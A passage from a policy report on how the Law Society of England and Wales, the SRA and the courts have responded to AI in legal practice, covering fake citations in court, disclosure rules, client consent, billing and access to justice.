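The Law Society may well have helped to bring this about. The government said it had responded to strong industry demand and to evidence from its consultation, in which the Law Society took part. The Law Society then welcomed the Lab as a way to test AI tools safely against the profession's existing standards, according to Thorne (2026). But the government did not credit the Law Society specifically, and an advisory lab was also quicker to set up because it needed no new legislation.

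Ministers had not given up on exemptions. In May 2026 they announced the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create sandbox powers and deliver the original Growth Lab proposals, according to a briefing by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2026). Three days before the launch, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the Lab would create a mechanism for "dynamic, evidence-led regulatory reform" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The LSB said that it and the other legal regulators would consider changing rules after the tests. The advisory Lab may therefore be a first stage, and the Law Society could still lose the argument over deregulation.

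The Law Society welcomed two other initiatives that month, an AI Adoption Plan and an AI Economics Institute to study the effect of AI on jobs, and again asked for help for smaller businesses and for training. It had raised both points in its 2024 submission on the industrial strategy, but the initiatives cover the whole economy, and there is no sign that the submission prompted them.

The LSB published its AI plan for 2026–27 in the same week as the Lab's launch. In it, the LSB promised better coordination between the legal regulators and more certainty about how their rules apply to AI. The Law Society had asked for something similar in January, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the LSB had been working on the problem for years and had issued formal guidance to regulators on technology in April 2024.

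The LSB's plan also shows why clarity may come slowly. *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27* (Dino, 2026) reports that regulators lack money and specialist staff and find it hard to coordinate with other sectors. The LSB asked the government for several years of funding and for help with research on how people move between AI tools and lawyers. Legal Futures' *Professional ethics network to push for "cultural step-change"* reports that the LSB had already failed to win a government-backed grant to test voluntary standards for consumer tools.

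In Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*, Orpin still favours minimum quality standards that companies could choose to adopt and consumers could recognise. The LSB already has legal powers to support voluntary schemes but has never used them. A voluntary scheme would partly meet the Law Society's request on consumer technology, though a company with a poor product could decline to join.

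### AI in court documents

In 2025, the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts, set up a working group on whether lawyers need new rules when they use AI to prepare court documents. Its members included Lisa McClory, representing the Law Society, and a representative of the Bar Council, which represents barristers, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The Law Society could therefore influence the proposals through its representative as well as its consultation response, though outsiders cannot measure the effect.

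In February 2026 the working group proposed that litigators declare that they have not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) would not require a declaration for minor uses such as transcription and spell checking. For most other documents, a named lawyer would only need to take responsibility.

The Law Society supported simple duties to disclose AI use, or to declare that AI was not used, in specified circumstances. It wanted gradual change, with guidance and training in place before any new court rules. According to Carey's *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents*, it also asked for a wider review of AI in the justice system and for urgent guidance covering everyone who uses the courts, including people without lawyers. Solicitor News' *Law Society calls for clear rules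 on AI use in court* (2026) adds that the Law Society urged the SRA to review its Code of Conduct.

Respondents disagreed about witness statements. Some feared that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that might not be obvious, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The working group considered over the summer whether a declaration would help or whether existing safeguards, such as cross-examination, were enough.

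The Council's final report came out in October 2026 with 15 recommendations. It kept the declaration for witnesses of fact, who should state that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses should disclose when AI has affected the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Lawyers would have no general duty to declare AI use in statements of case or written arguments, or to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

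The Law Society supported the declaration for witnesses, but the Council had proposed it before the Law Society responded. The Council also recommended that the legal regulators explore joint guidance on AI. This is close to the Law Society's request for SRA guidance but weaker, since regulators could explore the idea and then do nothing. A new practice direction, which would supplement the court rules, would introduce formal requirements, perhaps sooner than the Law Society wanted.

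The strongest evidence of the Law Society's influence concerns people who represent themselves. Their use of AI was outside the working group's remit, but respondents, including the Law Society, asked for guidance on it. The Council recommended that it and the committee that writes the civil court rules consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The Council explicitly linked this recommendation to the consultation responses. The Law Society shares the credit with the other respondents who asked, and the guidance has yet to be written.

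## Integrity: professional duties, client protection and access to justice

Most of the Law Society's work on integrity concerns solicitors' conduct, and its ethical basis is older than the strategy.

### The 2021 principles

The Law Society's *Lawtech and ethics principles report* (2021) followed two years of work, including interviews. It contains five principles for the design, development and use of lawtech:

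- regulatory compliance, meaning that the technology fits solicitors' professional rules
- lawfulness, meaning that it also complies with the general law
- capability, meaning that developers and users understand how it works and what risks and benefits it brings
- transparency, meaning that users and clients understand its design and use
- accountability, meaning that someone answers for the results

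The Law Society wanted the principles to help solicitors make informed decisions and ask suppliers better questions. It did not issue them as a practice note. Capability is probably the hardest principle to meet today, because even developers can't fully explain why a chatbot gives a particular answer. A solicitor can still learn what kinds of mistake a tool makes and check for them.

### False citations in court

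The issue became urgent when lawyers began citing cases that did not exist. The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), given on 6 June, dealt with two such incidents. In Ayinde, the barrister said she might have run web searches without realising that the results included AI summaries, according to the New Law Journal. In Al-Haroun, an £89.4m claim, the solicitor admitted relying on his client's research, which included 18 fake cases.

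The court held that free chatbots such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work, and this duty would remain even if the tools became more reliable.

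The court based this on existing rules. Under the SRA's code, solicitors must not mislead the court or waste its time, may make only properly arguable submissions, and remain accountable for work others do for them. The court also told managing partners, heads of barristers' chambers and regulators to take practical measures to ensure lawyers comply. It said it would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so.

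A court can respond to false citations with public criticism, an order to pay costs, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. It considers how the material came before the court, how quickly and truthfully the lawyer explained it, and what harm it did. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Public criticism alone will rarely be sufficient, and the court will usually refer the lawyer to the regulator. The Law Society explained these duties to members in its generative AI guide, though the guide wrongly dates the ruling to May.

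In April 2026 a county court judge applied the ruling to two solicitors in a much smaller case, *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, an appeal in a small claim over the return of goods (Grimshaw, 2026). The solicitors' documents cited one case for two different points, neither of which it supported, and gave it the reference number of an unrelated family case. They also contained the phrase "your client was a litigant in person", which reads like a chatbot's advice to a lawyer. The other side's barrister raised the problem with the court.

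The solicitor in charge said that a paralegal had prepared the research with electronic tools and might have used AI. He had reviewed the paralegal's summaries but had not checked the citations. The judge found a reckless disregard for accuracy rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead. The judge decided against contempt proceedings but referred the solicitor and the firm's director to the SRA, which will decide whether to take action.

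All the cited cases apparently existed, so checking them properly meant looking up the references and reading the judgments, not just confirming that each case was real. The solicitor in charge told the court that he had now read the SRA's and the Law Society's guidance on AI. He and the director had each completed an Open University course on generative AI four days before the hearing. The judge observed that there had been plenty of guidance for years. Publishing more may do little to help solicitors who read it only once they are in trouble.

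The main cause is sometimes poor management rather than individual carelessness. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* reports that another county court judge declined to refer a solicitor over two fake citations because the failure was mainly one of management. He instead made a wasted costs order against the firm, which he understood would bring the matter to the SRA anyway. Large commercial firms have had problems too. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, examined misleading statements in two letters to the court from Pinsent Masons. The SRA now cites the case in its warning about unchecked AI output.

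### The October 2026 practice note

On 21 October 2026, the Law Society published a practice note, *Using artificial intelligence in legal practice*, which explains how solicitors' existing duties apply when they use AI. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI doesn't replace professional duty*, the chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales had said after the Ayinde case that its AI strategy reinforced the need for responsible use. But the note followed a run of court cases and an SRA warning, and the Law Society would probably have needed to write it even if it had no AI strategy.

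The note's central point is that solicitors are accountable for work that AI produces, as they are for any other work. They must also keep their competence up to date, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

The amount of human involvement should depend on the risk, both in running the business and in legal work. For instance, a firm might spot-check an AI tool that sorts its own invoices, but a solicitor should check every line of a defence that AI has drafted. The Law Society leaves firms to assess the risk themselves. This suits a profession whose work varies widely, but a firm that underestimates the risk will check too little.

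The Law Society also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. Rose reported that it suggests solicitors treat AI output as sceptically as they would a trainee's work. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a supervisor who knows a trainee can often tell when the trainee is out of their depth, and can ask how they reached an answer. A chatbot may write just as fluently when it is wrong, and its explanation of how it reached an answer may be wrong too.

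Oversight matters even more for agentic AI, which the note and the Law Society's generative AI guide both define as AI whose main output is action. A solicitor can correct a draft settlement offer, but if the system has already emailed it to the other side, the client may be bound by it. The sensible safeguard is to require approval before any step that is hard to reverse.

### Consent and confidentiality

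In 2021 the Law Society's position was that firms should ask clients for consent before deploying AI, according to Rose. Its 2026 advice is more relaxed and depends on the use:

| Use of AI | What the Law Society advises |
|---|---|
| Internal administration | Specific disclosure or consent may not be necessary |
| A firm's own secure system that does not train on the data | Consent is unlikely to be necessary for this reason alone, but the firm should be open about the use |
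| Dealing with clients or advising them | Clients should understand where AI will play a part in their matter |
| Uses that could breach confidentiality, including training AI on client information | Specific consent is likely to be necessary |

The change is reasonable. Many ordinary office programs now include AI, and a client who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. Consent matters most where the client could lose something, such as control over confidential information. But a client who objects to AI on principle now has fewer chances to refuse. The Law Society suggests that firms may cover consent in the client care letter or terms of engagement, and clients can easily sign these without noticing the clause.

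Solicitors may also want to encourage clients to disclose their own use of AI. This would have helped in Al-Haroun if the solicitor had then checked the client's research.

### Charging for work done with AI

Under time-based billing, a firm may charge only for time it actually and properly spends. That can include time spent operating the AI system, checking and revising its output, and applying professional judgement, if this is consistent with the client care letter. The firm should explain any separate technology charge and agree it with the client in advance.

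Suppose a solicitor who charges £200 an hour used to spend five hours on a research memo and billed the client £1,000. With AI, the solicitor spends 10 minutes instructing the tool, 35 minutes checking the sources and 15 minutes revising the memo. The task now takes an hour, so the firm may charge £200 but nothing for the four hours it saved. If the client had agreed to a £30 technology charge, the bill would be £230.

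If the check revealed a serious mistake and the solicitor properly spent another two hours correcting it, the firm could charge £600 for the three hours. The client would bear part of the cost of the tool's unreliability, though the bill would still be lower than before.

The firm loses £800 of income from the original task unless it finds other work for the four hours. It could instead agree a fixed fee of £600 for future memos. The client would pay £400 less than under the old method, and the firm would earn £600 for about an hour's work. The rule on recorded time protects clients from invented hours, but it does not determine how firms and clients share the savings under other kinds of fee.

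### Negligence for not using AI

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on liability for harm from AI, according to Freshfields (2026). It concluded that English law could generally deal with such harm. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that professionals could be negligent if they use AI badly, for example by failing to check its output for errors and biases or to explain its use to clients. They could also be liable for not using AI when a competent member of the profession would have used it, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports. The statement does not bind courts, though the taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

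The Law Society says liability would depend on what a comparable, reasonable professional should have done. Professional rules and guidance, or a court's own assessment, might show that such a person should have used AI in that situation.

Suppose a solicitor searches 200,000 emails by hand and misses one the client needed. In Ayinde, the High Court noted that lawyers already use AI to manage large document exercises, so the client might plausibly argue that a competent solicitor would have used AI. A client whose solicitor had drafted a simple will without AI would have a much weaker case.

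The Law Society's decision not to issue guidance on when to use AI avoids setting a standard too early in a fast-moving field. But it leaves solicitors with no professional guidance to cite if they have to defend working without AI, and whether that choice is defensible could change as more of their colleagues adopt it.

### What the SRA requires

The SRA's Principles and Codes of Conduct bind solicitors. In 2026 the SRA published two documents that explain how these apply without adding new rules. One of these, its supervision guidance of 12 June, responded to the Court of Appeal's Mazur ruling rather than to AI. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the SRA expanded the guidance from nine pages to 24 and now accepts that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised person who properly directs and supervises them. The SRA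 (2026) reported that the Law Society was among the bodies that reviewed the guidance.

The guidance still matters for AI, because a supervisor may rely on work that someone else prepared with an AI tool. In Rodney, the solicitor relied on a paralegal's research. Under the SRA's rules, the solicitor remains accountable for the paralegal's work, including anything the paralegal takes from AI.

The SRA's warning notice of 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), says that solicitors should make sure every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports the argument. Relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence. Firms also need systems to manage the risks, so responsibility extends beyond the individual who used the AI.

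The notice's other main concern is confidentiality. One immigration solicitor admitted putting emails that explained Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to improve them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026). The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, said that putting such material into an "open source" tool like ChatGPT placed it in the public domain. This is imprecise, since ChatGPT is not open source and does not normally publish what users type. The SRA explains the risk better, warning that a provider may store the information or use it to improve the tool, depending on the terms and settings. The warning covers paid tools as well as free ones.

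Firms should enter client information into an AI tool only where suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards exist. They should confirm that outsiders cannot access the information, that the provider does not keep it longer than necessary, and that nobody trains a model on it without explicit authorisation. If a firm gets this wrong, the client may permanently lose legal professional privilege.

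The SRA's notice has more force than the Law Society's practice note. The SRA takes the notice into account when it regulates, and solicitors who fail to have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action. Ignoring the practice note carries no penalty in itself, though a solicitor who does so may also break an SRA rule. The notice refers readers to the Law Society's guides on generative AI and buying technology, which gives that voluntary advice some standing with the regulator.

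### Late warnings and weak checks

The SRA took 14 months after Ayinde to issue its warning notice. According to Burges Salmon, the High Court had sent the judgment to regulators and invited them to "consider as a matter of urgency" what more to do. By August 2026, senior judges had sent reports to the SRA and solicitors had reported themselves.

The SRA's notice came late, but its rules already covered the misconduct, and the SRA's *Risk Outlook report* (2023) had warned about hallucinations in November 2023. An earlier notice threatening disciplinary action might still have reached solicitors who had ignored a general report on risk. The Law Society published its practice note even later, although its generative AI guide had already covered the main duties.

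Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026), an opinion article that calls for a change of culture, raises a more basic objection to relying on lawyers to check AI's output. It argues that the profession's response to failures of supervision misunderstands the nature of that output. Checking works well for some errors, such as invented citations, because anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. It works less well for omissions. If an AI memo cites five genuine cases but leaves out a sixth that overruled one of them, a solicitor who checks only the five summaries may find nothing wrong.

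Besides relying on individual checks, the SRA requires supervision, competent staff and effective systems. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) points out that AI increases scrutiny of whether firms can show they were in control. A record of who checked what would help a firm show this, but it would not prove that the checks were good. A firm that does thorough research from scratch to catch omissions may lose much of the time AI saved.

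### Access to justice

Accurate court documents support the rule of law, so the guidance on citations contributes something to the second half of the integrity outcome. But the guidance mostly prevents harm from AI. The strategy also requires responsible AI to help people obtain justice, and there is much less evidence of that.

The Law Society's main proposal is the free AI tool, modelled on NHS 111, that it urged the government to create in 2025. The proposal comes from its 21st Century Justice project, which looks for affordable ways to improve civil justice. A tenant facing eviction might use the tool to find out whether the landlord's notice was valid and which law centre could help. It could be valuable to someone who doesn't know that their problem is a legal one. It would do less for a tenant whose local law centre had no appointments.

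People would also have to trust the tool, and the human oversight that consumers want would be expensive in a free national service. The tool could be limited to explaining options and directing people to help, but some users would probably treat its explanations as advice.

Grimshaw wrote that the use of AI in the courts appeared to be increasing exponentially, particularly among people representing themselves. AI may help some of them understand the law or set out a claim, but it can also mislead them. According to the Law Society's generative AI guide, a person appearing without a lawyer in a tax tribunal in 2023 unknowingly relied on fictitious cases from an AI tool. Such errors also affect other court users, because they cause extra hearings that take up court time.

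More autonomous systems are unlikely to have widened access yet. *The future of agentic AI in the justice system*, an October 2026 report cited in the same guide, found that the justice system was not yet using fully agentic AI. Garfield.Law is a more promising example, since it helps small businesses pursue debts that might not justify a solicitor's usual fees. But we could not tell from its number of customers how many would otherwise have given up, or how many recovered their money. There seems to be no published evidence that AI has increased the share of people in England and Wales who resolve their legal problems fairly.
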